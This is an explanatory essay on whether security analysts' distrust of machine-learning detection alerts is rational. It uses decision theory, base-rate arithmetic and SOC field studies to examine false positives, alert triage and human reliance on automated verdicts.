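# Is security analysts' skepticism of machine-learning detections rational?

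## How analysts use machine-learning verdicts and what they doubt about them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems, triages alerts and responds to attacks. Much of its work starts with software that labels a file, a login or a stretch of network traffic as suspicious. Some of this software uses machine learning, which means it learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Analysts often doubt its labels and re-check them, discount them or, under pressure, ignore them. This skepticism can protect an organization from unreliable software, but it can also lead analysts to dismiss correct labels. Whether it helps depends on how often the software is right compared with the analyst, and on how much harm their mistakes do.

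### From event to escalation

Computers, network equipment and cloud services log events such as a program starting, a user logging in, or a server sending data to an outside address. A detector is any system that labels an event, a file or a pattern of behavior as suspicious and raises an alert. The alert usually goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects the logs and alerts of many tools in one place, and then to a first-tier analyst's queue.

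That analyst performs triage, the first decision on whether to close, investigate or escalate an alert. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, an interview study of SOC staff by Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an "impossible traveler" alert, in which one account has logged in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The analyst checks whose account it is, whether the company's own remote-access service makes the user appear to be abroad, and what the account did after the second login. If remote access explains everything, the analyst closes the alert as a benign trigger, one that correctly matched its condition but had a legitimate cause. If the account then gave itself new privileges, the analyst escalates the alert. Second-tier staff then investigate in depth, and responders contain the attack, for instance by locking the account.

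This arrangement is close to universal. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, covers the tenth annual survey of SOCs by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Nearly 100% of respondents had an alerting and triage function. Some hand the first tier to an outside service that escalates to internal staff. Responses also appear to depend heavily on alerts. According to a vendor-written ITWeb article about the same survey, 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoints (laptops, servers and the like) among the most frequent triggers for a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 63% named evidence that analysts found by hunting for it.

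Detectors come in two broad kinds, rules and learned detectors. A rule is a pattern that a person wrote down, such as "alert if a file matches this known malware signature" or "alert if one account appears in two countries within an hour". A learned detector gets its pattern from examples. Some are trained on many files labeled malicious or benign to separate the two groups. Others build a baseline of normal activity on one network and flag departures from it. Learned detectors can therefore catch variants that nobody wrote a rule for, but an analyst cannot trace their alerts to a single written condition.

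The analyst sees a verdict, a label for one item that often comes with a score. In interviews for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues used a typical verdict as a prompt: a file is "malicious" with 90% confidence. The score alone does not show whether the tool is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten files with that score really are malicious. Some tools add reasons, for example that the file contacted a server attackers are known to use or that it resembles three known pieces of malware. The triage tools of 2025 and 2026 that run on large language models can also write a summary of the alert, an assessment and a recommended next step in ordinary prose.

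### Two ways to be wrong

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a benign item that it labels malicious, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. The counts below are hypothetical and assume a detector that examines 10,000 events.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
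| Benign | 160 (false positives) | 9,790 (true negatives) | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 alerts | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The other 160 alerts are false alarms, so the false alarm share is 80%. The false positive rate divides those 160 by all 9,950 benign items, which gives about 1.6%. An analyst who complains that four in five alerts are junk and an engineer who reports a false positive rate under 2% are therefore describing the same events. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

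Analysts also notice false positives more readily than missed attacks. All 160 false positives enter the analyst's queue, but the ten missed attacks raise no alert, so the team learns of them later, if at all, from damage or another tool.

### A verdict, a product, a technology

"Analysts don't trust machine learning" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. An analyst may doubt a single verdict, thinking that a login alert is probably just the remote-access service again. That doubt should be judged on the facts of the case, and an analyst who knows the network may have facts that the detector lacks. An analyst may also doubt a particular product because it has flooded the queue for months. The relevant evidence is then the tool's record at that site, including the alerts that turned out to be real. Or an analyst may doubt the technology itself and want no learned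 model to decide anything, whoever built it. One bad product can't support that view, which would require results from many products, compared with what rules and people achieve on the same job.

Analysts can hold any one of these doubts without the others. An analyst may rate a product highly and still override its verdict on a server because that server always behaves oddly. Surveys tend not to separate the three doubts, since people asked about "AI tools" may answer about all of them at once. Interviews can separate them a little better.

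### What practitioners doubted before language models

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022 through personal contacts, the freelance marketplace Upwork and social media. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered which classification tools people used, how machine-learning tools compared with rules, and whether various explanations would help. Only two of the 18 were security analysts by job title. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester (someone organizations pay to attack their systems). Twelve had built classification tools. The study is therefore a good guide to how security practitioners talk about machine-learning detectors, but a weaker guide to the views of first-tier analysts who work through the alert queue.

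Ten participants named effectiveness, the ability to classify correctly, as a factor in choosing a tool. The study contrasts this with earlier research that treated usability, especially the lack of explanations, as the main obstacle. The counts don't fully support that contrast, because just as many participants named usability. They do show that better explanations would not have resolved every complaint. Participants were not dismissive of machine learning, however. Seventeen saw weaknesses in how well it classifies and 15 saw strengths, so at least 14 saw both.

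Participants repeatedly raised false positives as a weakness. A learned detector generalizes from its examples, so it can catch unfamiliar attacks but also flags unfamiliar harmless activity. One researcher said that pushing the false positive rate very low sometimes means losing many true positives. The author of a rule, by contrast, can make it narrow. One manager said that customers who find a tool's false positives annoying will "immediately throw it out". Participants did not describe the same reaction to missed attacks, reasoning that every tool misses some and that a second tool may catch them. I would guess that customers also react more strongly to false alarms because they see all of them and few of the misses, though the interviews cannot confirm this.

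## What it means for distrust to be rational

A customer who drops a detector because most of its alerts are false has formed a belief and acted on it. The belief may be accurate, but dropping the detector could still be a mistake if its few real alerts would have exposed attacks that no other tool would have caught. A belief is rational when it fits the evidence. For example, an analyst who has seen 4 real attacks among a tool's last 200 alerts should expect about 2% of similar alerts to be real. An action is rational when, given that belief, it has the best expected result among the analyst's options.

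Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction for people who decide whether to follow an AI's recommendation. Researchers usually define good reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes two failures, since a person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or may judge that correctly and then choose badly. Accuracy figures can correct a mistaken belief, but they do little for someone who already knows them and isn't motivated to work through the case. A SOC manager who responds to ignored alerts by presenting test results is assuming that the analysts' beliefs are wrong, but the analysts may believe the figures and lack the time to investigate.

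### What an analyst can do with a doubt

Suppose a detector gives a login a 90% score for account takeover, but the analyst thinks the employee is probably traveling. The analyst disbelieves the detector, but that doesn't determine what the analyst does next. The analyst can check by looking at the employee's calendar or calling them. They can also give the verdict less weight, say by treating it as a 30% chance and moving the alert down the queue until another sign of trouble appears. Or they can ignore the verdict and close the alert without reading it.

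People who say they don't trust a tool may still rely on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. Their example is a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is still the best option. Similarly, a SOC analyst who checks an alert may appear to distrust the detector, but is relying on it to pick one login out of thousands for attention. An analyst who ignores the alert doesn't use that information.

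### Judging the decision or the outcome

Closing an alert unread can be a bad decision even if the alert turns out to be harmless. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI had the better expected performance. Outcome grades are especially misleading in security work. If 2% of a tool's alerts are real, an analyst who closes all of them unread will be right 49 times out of 50, no matter how much damage the missed attacks do.

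Small samples can also mislead. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which an AI gets seven of ten yes-or-no decisions right. A person who reverses three of its recommendations at random still beats the AI's score 18.3% of the time. So a few successful overrides in a month are weak evidence that an analyst knows better than the tool.

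### The investigation rule

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, which depends on both how rare attacks are and how good the detector is. Let L be the loss if the attack is not stopped, d the chance that investigating now prevents that loss, and c the cost of investigating.

- If the analyst closes the alert, the expected loss is p × L.
- If the analyst investigates, the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L.

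Investigating is cheaper when p × d × L exceeds c.

If p = 2% and c = $25, investigation pays when d × L exceeds $25 / 0.02, or $1,250. Fifty such alerts cost $1,250 to investigate, and on average one of them is real. If investigators stop the damage half the time, the attack has to threaten more than $2,500 in damage for investigation to pay. Someone taking over an account in the payroll department could easily do that much harm, but an unwanted toolbar on a spare laptop probably could not.

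An analyst can therefore rightly think that an alert is probably false and still be wrong to ignore it. Arguments for distrust often consider only p and leave out d and L. Nobody knows d or L precisely, but the analyst only needs to know whether their product is above or below $1,250, which is obvious for many alerts.

If another tool would have caught the attack anyway, the investigation prevents less, so d is lower. It also falls as an alert waits in the queue. The cost c includes the effort of reading whatever the tool supplies. The University at Buffalo School of Management's news item *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes doctoral candidate Raghvendra Singh's interviews with 32 security professionals. According to the item, AI tools leave analysts with fewer alerts, but each comes with explanations, confidence scores and evidence that someone has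 to assess. Singh calls this "explanation load". The item gives no figures for the extra time.

A cheap first check can greatly reduce the cost of finding an attack. Suppose a $2 lookup of the company's remote-access records clears 40 of the 50 alerts above and never clears a real attack. The team spends $100 on lookups and $250 investigating the remaining ten, so it finds the one attack for $350 instead of $1,250. An analyst who briefly checks every alert and fully investigates only a few may be following a better policy than a colleague who either opens a full case or does nothing.

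The rule covers only the decision to investigate. Disconnecting a server because of a false verdict might cost thousands of dollars, so an analyst who investigates at a probability of 2% can sensibly want a much higher one before disconnecting anything.

### When alerts compete for time

Most queues hold more alerts than analysts can investigate, so an analyst who wants the most protection from a shift should rank them by p × d × L / c, the expected saving per unit of cost. Here are four hypothetical alerts for an analyst with one hour left, with c measured in time.

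| Alert | p | d × L | Minutes | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious attachment on a laptop | 30% | $4,000 | 15 | $1,200 | $80 |
| Odd process on the server that controls logins | 2% | $100,000 | 30 | $2,000 | $67 |
| Login from an unusual country | 5% | $12,000 | 10 | $600 | $60 |
| Adware on a laptop | 90% | $50 | 10 | $45 | $4.50 |

All four alerts pass the investigation rule if a minute of the analyst's time costs a dollar, but together they need 65 minutes and the analyst has 60. An analyst who ranks them by expected saving per minute handles the top three in 55 minutes and saves an expected $3,800. An analyst who ranks them by probability opens the adware alert first, then the attachment and the login. Those three take 35 minutes and save an expected $1,845, and the remaining 25 minutes are too few for the server alert.

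So it can be right to skip the alert that is most likely to be real and spend half the hour on one that is 98% likely to be false. The ranking is only approximate when single alerts take up a large share of the available time, because the analyst may then do better by comparing combinations of alerts. But it is a fairer test of a busy analyst than the number of ignored alerts, because even a rational analyst will leave some alerts worth investigating uninvestigated and should be judged on whether those were the right ones to skip.

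### Doubting a "benign" verdict

Analysts also doubt detectors' benign verdicts. The same rule applies, with p now meaning the probability that an item labeled benign is really an attack. The earlier hypothetical detector passed 9,800 events, of which 10 were attacks, so p is about 0.1%. At $25 a check, a check is worthwhile only if d × L exceeds $24,500, and rechecking everything would cost $245,000 to find ten attacks. Rechecking every benign verdict will rarely be worthwhile, but rechecking a few items with a very large L, such as administrators' accounts, might be.

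A triage tool that closes alerts is a different case because it handles only items that a detector has already flagged, and attacks are more common among those. Suppose that a language-model tool closes 120 of the detector's 200 alerts and that 3 of the 120 are real attacks. Then p is 2.5%, and a $25 check pays for itself once d × L exceeds $1,000. The tool's "benign" verdict therefore deserves far more rechecking than the detector's.

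In practice the team rarely knows how many attacks the tool has closed. Reopening a random sample helps the team estimate p, a benefit that the rule leaves out, but the sample has to be large. If analysts reopen 200 closed alerts and find no attacks, they can say with 95% confidence only that the share of attacks is below about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). Rechecking could still be worth the cost wherever d × L is above about $1,700.

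### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two failures of reliance on automation, misuse and disuse, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates with overreliance and underreliance. Appropriate reliance on a detector avoids both misuse, which is accepting verdicts the analyst should have rejected, and disuse, which is rejecting verdicts the analyst should have accepted.

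Consider 100 alerts that an analyst and a model each label malicious or benign, working separately.

| | Cases | Correct if the analyst accepts the model's verdict | Correct if the analyst keeps their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

An analyst who always accepts the verdict scores 80, and one who always relies on their own judgment instead scores 70. Perfect selection, which means siding with whichever is right in every disagreement, scores 90. Selection can't earn the remaining ten points because the verdict and the analyst's judgment are both wrong in those cases.

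The choice matters only in the 30 cases where they disagree. Each correct override adds one right answer to the 80, and each mistaken override removes one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding therefore helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this in general, along with a limit on the number of overrides. For example, a person who overrides more than 20 of every 100 verdicts from a model that is 90% accurate cannot beat it, however well they choose, because at most ten of those overrides can correct a mistake and the rest must be wrong.

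Analysts must also doubt the right alerts, not just the right number of them. A perfect selector in the table overrides 10 times out of 30. An analyst who also overrides 10 times, but picks the cases at random, will be right about three times and wrong about seven, for a score of roughly 77, which is worse than accepting everything. Guo and colleagues distinguish reliance loss (following the AI too often or too rarely) from discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases). They reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If SOC analysts are similar, they would gain more from learning which alerts the tool gets wrong than from being told to trust it more or less.

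Schemmer and colleagues offer two measures of this ability. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. In the example, an analyst who overrides the model 12 times, 8 of them correctly, scores 84 overall and 80% on both measures. A colleague who overrides it 6 times, 5 of them correctly, also scores 84, but with 95% relative AI reliance and 50% relative self-reliance. The colleague wrongly overrides the model only once (disuse) but misses half of the available corrections (misuse).

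Neither measure includes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). Older studies did count them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, explains that the traditional approach records overreliance whenever someone accepts a wrong verdict, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. An analyst who accepted every AI verdict in the table would have 20 errors of overreliance by that count and 10 by Schemmer and colleagues' count.

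These measures also need careful interpretation. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, participants who got advice without explanations switched only about 30% of the time, which the researchers interpret as considerable underreliance. But the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and these participants got about 55% right on their own, so sticking with their own answers was not a bad policy.

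Applying these measures in a SOC is harder still, because they require analysts to make a judgment before seeing the model's verdict. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many real settings never make this initial judgment, and in a SOC an alert normally arrives with its verdict attached. A SOC could hide the verdict on a sample of alerts to see what analysts decide without it. It could not rely on percentages from the research literature with much confidence, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

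### When errors cost different amounts

The "more than half" threshold assumes that the two errors cost the same, which is seldom true in security. In the earlier alert, where d × L is $1,250 and a check costs $25, closing the alert against a "malicious" verdict pays only if the chance of an attack is below 2%, so such overrides have to be right more than 98% of the time. Reopening an item that a tool has labeled benign pays if more than 2% of such overrides are right.

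Counting errors would therefore mislead a manager about which analysts are doing well. On these numbers, an analyst who reopens closed alerts saves the organization money even if nine in ten of those decisions are wrong, while one who closes alerts against the detector's advice loses it money even if nine in ten are right. For a related reason, Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of counting mistakes, since a count treats trivial and serious errors alike.

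### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a detector is 90% sure that a laptop has adware, a check costs $25 and finding the adware would save $20. The expected saving is $18, less than the cost of the check, so the analyst should leave the alert alone even though the verdict is very probably correct. A researcher who grades by outcomes would record this as disuse, or too little reliance on the detector. The same researcher would record misuse, or too much reliance, if an analyst accepted a wrong "benign" verdict on a low-value machine without reading the evidence, although checking would have cost more than it was expected to save.

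People do seem to make this trade-off. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a right answer matters much more to them, as when emailing their boss rather than labeling the sentiment of a tweet. Ibrahim and colleagues add that when a task needs more time or attention than people have, they may accept the model's output without verifying it. A workable definition of appropriate reliance has to include the time and attention that checking takes. Reliance is appropriate if no other response the analyst had the time and attention for had a better expected result. If checking a class of alerts is never worth the effort, the SOC should probably stop raising them, since even closing an alert unread takes a moment.

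When a model's errors follow no pattern that the analyst can detect, the best policy, as Schemmer and colleagues note, is always to follow whichever of them, analyst or model, performs better on average. In the 100-case example, that means accepting all 100 verdicts. Knowing that the model is wrong one time in five gives the analyst no reason to override any particular verdict. Even if general skepticism about a tool is accurate, it does not justify overriding the tool unless the analyst also has some idea of where it fails or a better average record.

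The analyst is in a better position than this suggests, for two reasons. First, detectors often fail in patterns, so someone who knows that the backup server sets off the same false alarm every night can judge that one alert very well. Second, an analyst can pull the logs and find out whether an alert is real, whereas participants in the hotel-review experiment could only keep or change their answer. When p × d × L exceeds c, an analyst who is unsure should check.

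An analyst's incentives can also differ from the organization's. Singh's interviewees said they consider both whether the AI is correct and whether a decision would withstand scrutiny from regulators, lawyers or auditors. Their organizations also use second opinions, dual approvals and written records when someone overrides an AI recommendation. These procedures add work when an analyst overrides the AI, but usually not when the analyst agrees with it. An analyst who is fairly sure that a verdict is wrong may accept it to avoid half an hour of paperwork, which is rational for the analyst and bad for the employer. An analyst who expects blame for every missed attack, and none for wasted hours, has the opposite incentive and will investigate far too much. The L and c in the rule are the organization's, so analysts will follow it reliably only if their own incentives roughly match the organization's.

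## Why most alerts can be false even when the detector is good

The investigation rule depends on p, the probability that an alert is a real attack, and p depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector's accuracy. If attacks are very rare among the items a detector examines, it can catch 90% of them and mislabel only one benign item in a thousand, and 98% of its alerts can still be false. This is because there are so many benign items that even the tiny share it mislabels can far outnumber the attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how severe this effect could be in computer security. His longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the result with published tests of detectors.

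### From false positive rate to precision

Precision depends on the detector's recall r, its false positive rate F, and the base rate b, which is the share of all examined items that are attacks. Flagged attacks make up b × r of all items, and flagged benign items make up (1 − b) × F. Precision is the flagged attacks divided by everything flagged:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. Someone testing a detector can run known attacks through it and measure how often an attack produces an alert. An analyst needs to know how likely it is that an alert came from an attack, which also depends on the base rate.

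Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and faces two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate of attack records is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Suppose the site has a detector that judges each record separately and flags 90% of attack records and 0.1% of harmless ones.

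- It flags 18 of the 20 attack records (20 × 0.9).
- It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 benign records (999,980 × 0.001).
- Precision is 18 / 1,018, or about 1.8%.

At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing the queue would take about 255 hours of work a day. Axelsson's site has one security officer, who probably has other duties.

Raising recall to 100% adds only two true alerts and brings precision to 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 leaves 10 false alerts, so precision rises to 18 / 28, or 64%, and the day's work falls to seven hours. At this base rate, most alerts are real only if the false positive rate is below about 1.8 in 100,000. This is why Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be.

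The table gives precision at 90% recall for other combinations.

| Base rate | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 47% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% | 99.9% |

The middle column describes the same detector in three settings. Its alerts are nearly all false in one and nearly all real in another.

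### What counts as one item

The 255 hours come from counting records, but Axelsson counted events. He grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that every intrusion is one event. A 0.1% false positive rate then produces 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and the work falls to about 25 hours a day. Precision stays at about 1.8%, because the base rate is still two in 100,000. He admitted he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records.

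Grouping alerts into cases also changes precision. Suppose the SIEM merges all the alerts from one intrusion into a single case, so the 18 true alerts become two cases. If the 1,000 false alerts are unrelated to each other, the queue holds 1,002 cases and precision drops to 0.2%. If 900 of the false alerts come from one backup job and the SIEM merges those too, 103 cases remain and precision is back near 2%.

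So two published precision figures are hard to compare unless they use the same unit. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which evaluates detection and language-model triage on simulated data, measures precision per alert and recall per attack case. That makes sense for a SOC, which spends its time on alerts and is harmed by missed attacks. But the two figures shouldn't be combined in the formula above, which requires every rate to be in the same unit.

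Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and noted that real figures on intrusions were hard to find. His figure of two intrusions a day also refers to attempts, which may fail. Data from a working SOC show how much the result depends on whether failed attempts count.

### What 14 million alerts were about

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, along with the center's forensic reports on successful attacks. Zeek, a network monitoring tool, raised the alerts between April 2018 and July 2022 by matching activity against predefined rules. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

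| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

An automatic system handled about 45% of these alerts, mostly by blocking the addresses that caused them. That left roughly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If each alert took 15 minutes, nine people working eight-hour days could review 288, or about 2% of them.

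The 0.01% figure is easy to misread. One attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts, and two others produced the remaining 13. Without that one attack, the share would have been about one in a million. But if a correct alert about a failed attack counts as true, precision is at least 27%. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers were for failures in the logging system, not attacks.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues' 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cites the 0.01% as a sign of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. The figure is consistent with that problem, but it is a precision, not a base rate. Low precision can come from rare attacks, from rules that match routine activity, or from alerts that only pass on information, and the center had all three.

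The noisy attack began at 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files. The rules raised no alert for either step. Alerts began at 3:44, when the server started scanning outside machines, and 1,100 of them concerned the server before an analyst cut it off at 7:11. By comparison, the average machine at the center raised 0.14 alerts in a four-hour window. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant Zeek alert, and users or other tools found them.

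This evidence comes from one SOC at an open research center. Outside scientists connect to the center from all over the world, which makes hostile logins harder to spot. Yang and colleagues warn against generalizing from it, but it is much better evidence than an assumed base rate.

### When the alert is correct and nothing is wrong

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic introduced the idea of a benign trigger in *99% False Positives* (2022). They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of which monitor other organizations for a fee. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Their estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, and another said 50 in 200.

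The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. When the researchers asked what people meant by "false positive", some distinguished alarms with no security event behind them from alarms that did match what they were meant to match. One interviewee described rules that correctly flag outdated versions of Java every time. Many companies knowingly run old versions, so the rules produce many alerts that nobody acts on.

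Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most reported false positives are benign triggers. Their evidence for "most" is thin, because it comes from a few interviewees' impressions and no counts. However, Yang and colleagues' counts support the conclusion. Excluding attacks and attempted attacks, 67% of the alerts were benign triggers, counting only the clear cases.

Whether one of these alerts is wrong depends on what it reports. "This machine runs an old version of Java" is true. But the interviewee who gave that example also described a furniture seller whose sales of a "drop table" set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database, because "drop table" is also a database command. The rule matched the text correctly, but the alarm was false because there was no attack. A learned detector that labels a legitimate administrator's script "malicious" is wrong in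 the same way. A detector that reports only that something is unusual is easier to defend.

Separating benign triggers from other false alarms doesn't change p, because neither is an attack, but benign triggers need a different remedy. Legitimate activity can look exactly like malware in the data the detector receives, and a more accurate model working from the same data will then make the same mistake. The model needs other information, such as whether a penetration test is under way. The supercomputing center's analysts had some of this information, but the researchers still had to compile lists of approved scanners and outdated systems by hand and confirm some cases with users or administrators.

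A SOC can write such exceptions into its rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how they accumulate in rule repositories and stay there. Each exception also causes the rule to miss an attacker who acts from an excluded address. A team that complains about benign triggers may therefore be right about its alert queue and still gain little from replacing the detector.

### Precision in newer detectors

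In newer measurements, the share of alerts that are real ranges from almost zero to about 80%, and most of that variation is due more to what the detectors examined than to how good they were.

*Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports that a neural network caught about 98.8% of attacks on a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of about 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for an older learning method. The paper calculates that on a network with 50,000 flows (records of connections) an hour, this would cut false alerts from 2,750 to 1,000 an hour, which it presents as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function. But if each alert takes 15 minutes to check, 1,000 alerts an hour would keep 250 analysts busy around the clock. At Axelsson's base rate, about one alert in 1,000 would be real. A good benchmark score can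 hide this because, as Yang and colleagues point out, benchmark data usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does.

Microsoft reports far higher precision in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026). Customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 alerts from its generative-AI detector and judged 80.1% correct. The company measured its own product, and customers who grade alerts may not be typical. The detector also examines incidents that other tools have already raised, where attacks are much more common than in raw logs. Most of its errors came from ambiguous data, unclear customer feedback or legitimate administrative work that resembled an attack.

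The same effect applies to language-model triage. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on 794 alerts, of which 475 were real. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones, so about 84% of the alerts it called real were real. At the same rates, if only 20 of 1,000 alerts were real, it would keep about 19 real alerts and 261 false ones, and only 7% of the alerts it called real would be real. It would still be useful because it would cut the queue by more than 70%, but an analyst who had read the 84% figure would feel misled.

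Precision can be a poor measure of how much trouble a detector causes. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious Python packages (ready-made code that programmers download) in two settings. For the maintainers of the main public package collection, the detector was set to a false positive rate of 0.1% and produced 2.48 true and 2.18 false alerts a day, a precision of 53%. For a software company that used 584 packages, it was set to be much more sensitive, with a false positive rate of 10% in an earlier test. The company got 46 alerts in 37 days, all of them false because nobody attacked its packages during that time. Precision was zero, but reviewing the alerts took only a few minutes a day.

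None of these studies runs a learned detector and a set of rules on the same live traffic, so they can't show which is more precise. Field data of any kind are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that few had tested their systems in production.

In 2000, Axelsson made a rough comparison between other people's test results and the false positive rate his scenario allows. The methods that flag unusual behavior had rates at least ten times higher. The best rule-based detector in a test for the US military's research agency came close to the required level, but so did two methods that learned from sequences of system calls. He doubted the military test, partly because the researchers had changed the attacks between training and testing but, he suspected, not the harmless background traffic, which would make the false positive rates look too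 low.

### Does low precision justify distrust?

The argument from base rates to distrust goes roughly like this.

1. Attacks are a tiny share of what detectors examine.
2. Detectors' false positive rates are not low enough to make up for that.
3. Most alerts are therefore false.
4. An analyst should therefore presume that any given alert is false.
5. Analysts are therefore right to distrust machine-learning detectors.

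Attacks are rare in raw logs but much less rare among items that another tool has already picked out, as in Microsoft's case. Their frequency also varies over time. On the day of the database attack, the supercomputing center's rules raised 17,839 alerts, and 6% of them came from the attack, compared with 0.01% over the whole period. An analyst who assumed the long-run average that day would have underestimated the share of real alerts by a factor of several hundred.

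False positive rates vary too, and the SOC has some control over them. It can raise a detector's threshold, though it will then miss more attacks. It can also find out which rules produce the false alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the rules that a commercial SOC ran for two of its largest customers and found that a minority of rules produced most of the alerts. Suppose that 900 of the 1,018 alerts in Axelsson's scenario come from one rule that never finds an attack. The other 118 alerts then contain all 18 real ones, so 15% of them are true. An analyst who presumed that every alert had the tool's overall 2% chance of being true would be wrong about both groups.

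Still, when an analyst knows only that a detector with 1.8% precision has raised an alert, the alert is probably false and the analyst should think so. What doesn't follow is that the alert says nothing. The standard measure of what it says is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an alert if the record is an attack divided by the chance of an alert if it is benign. Here it is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Bayes' theorem has a simple form in these terms:

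odds of an attack after the alert = likelihood ratio × odds before the alert

Before the alert, the odds that a record came from an attack were 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000. The alert multiplies those odds by 900, to 18 to 1,000, or about 1 to 56. This raises the probability of an attack from 0.002% to 1.8%. An analyst would have to read 900,000 randomly chosen records, on average, to find 18 from attacks, but would find the same number by reading the detector's 1,018 alerts. A detector that flagged records by coin flip would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would leave the odds unchanged.

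The alert is therefore probably false but still worth attention. By the investigation rule, a $25 check is worthwhile if catching a real attack would save more than about $1,400 on average. Axelsson thought that with precision this low, security officers would soon learn to ignore every alarm. He may have been right, but that isn't evidence that they should ignore alarms.

The case for distrusting machine learning in particular has the least support. Bayes' theorem applies the same way whether a person wrote the detector's pattern or a program learned it, so rare attacks would lower the precision of both kinds of detector. The best field data on low precision come from rules, since the supercomputing center's alerts were rule-based and only 2 of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used machine-learning tools. One of their interviewees did give a reason to expect worse from learned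 detectors, saying that people don't behave the same way every day, so a model of normal behavior will keep raising false alarms. That may well be true, but testing it would require comparing the false positive rates of learned detectors and rules on the same network.

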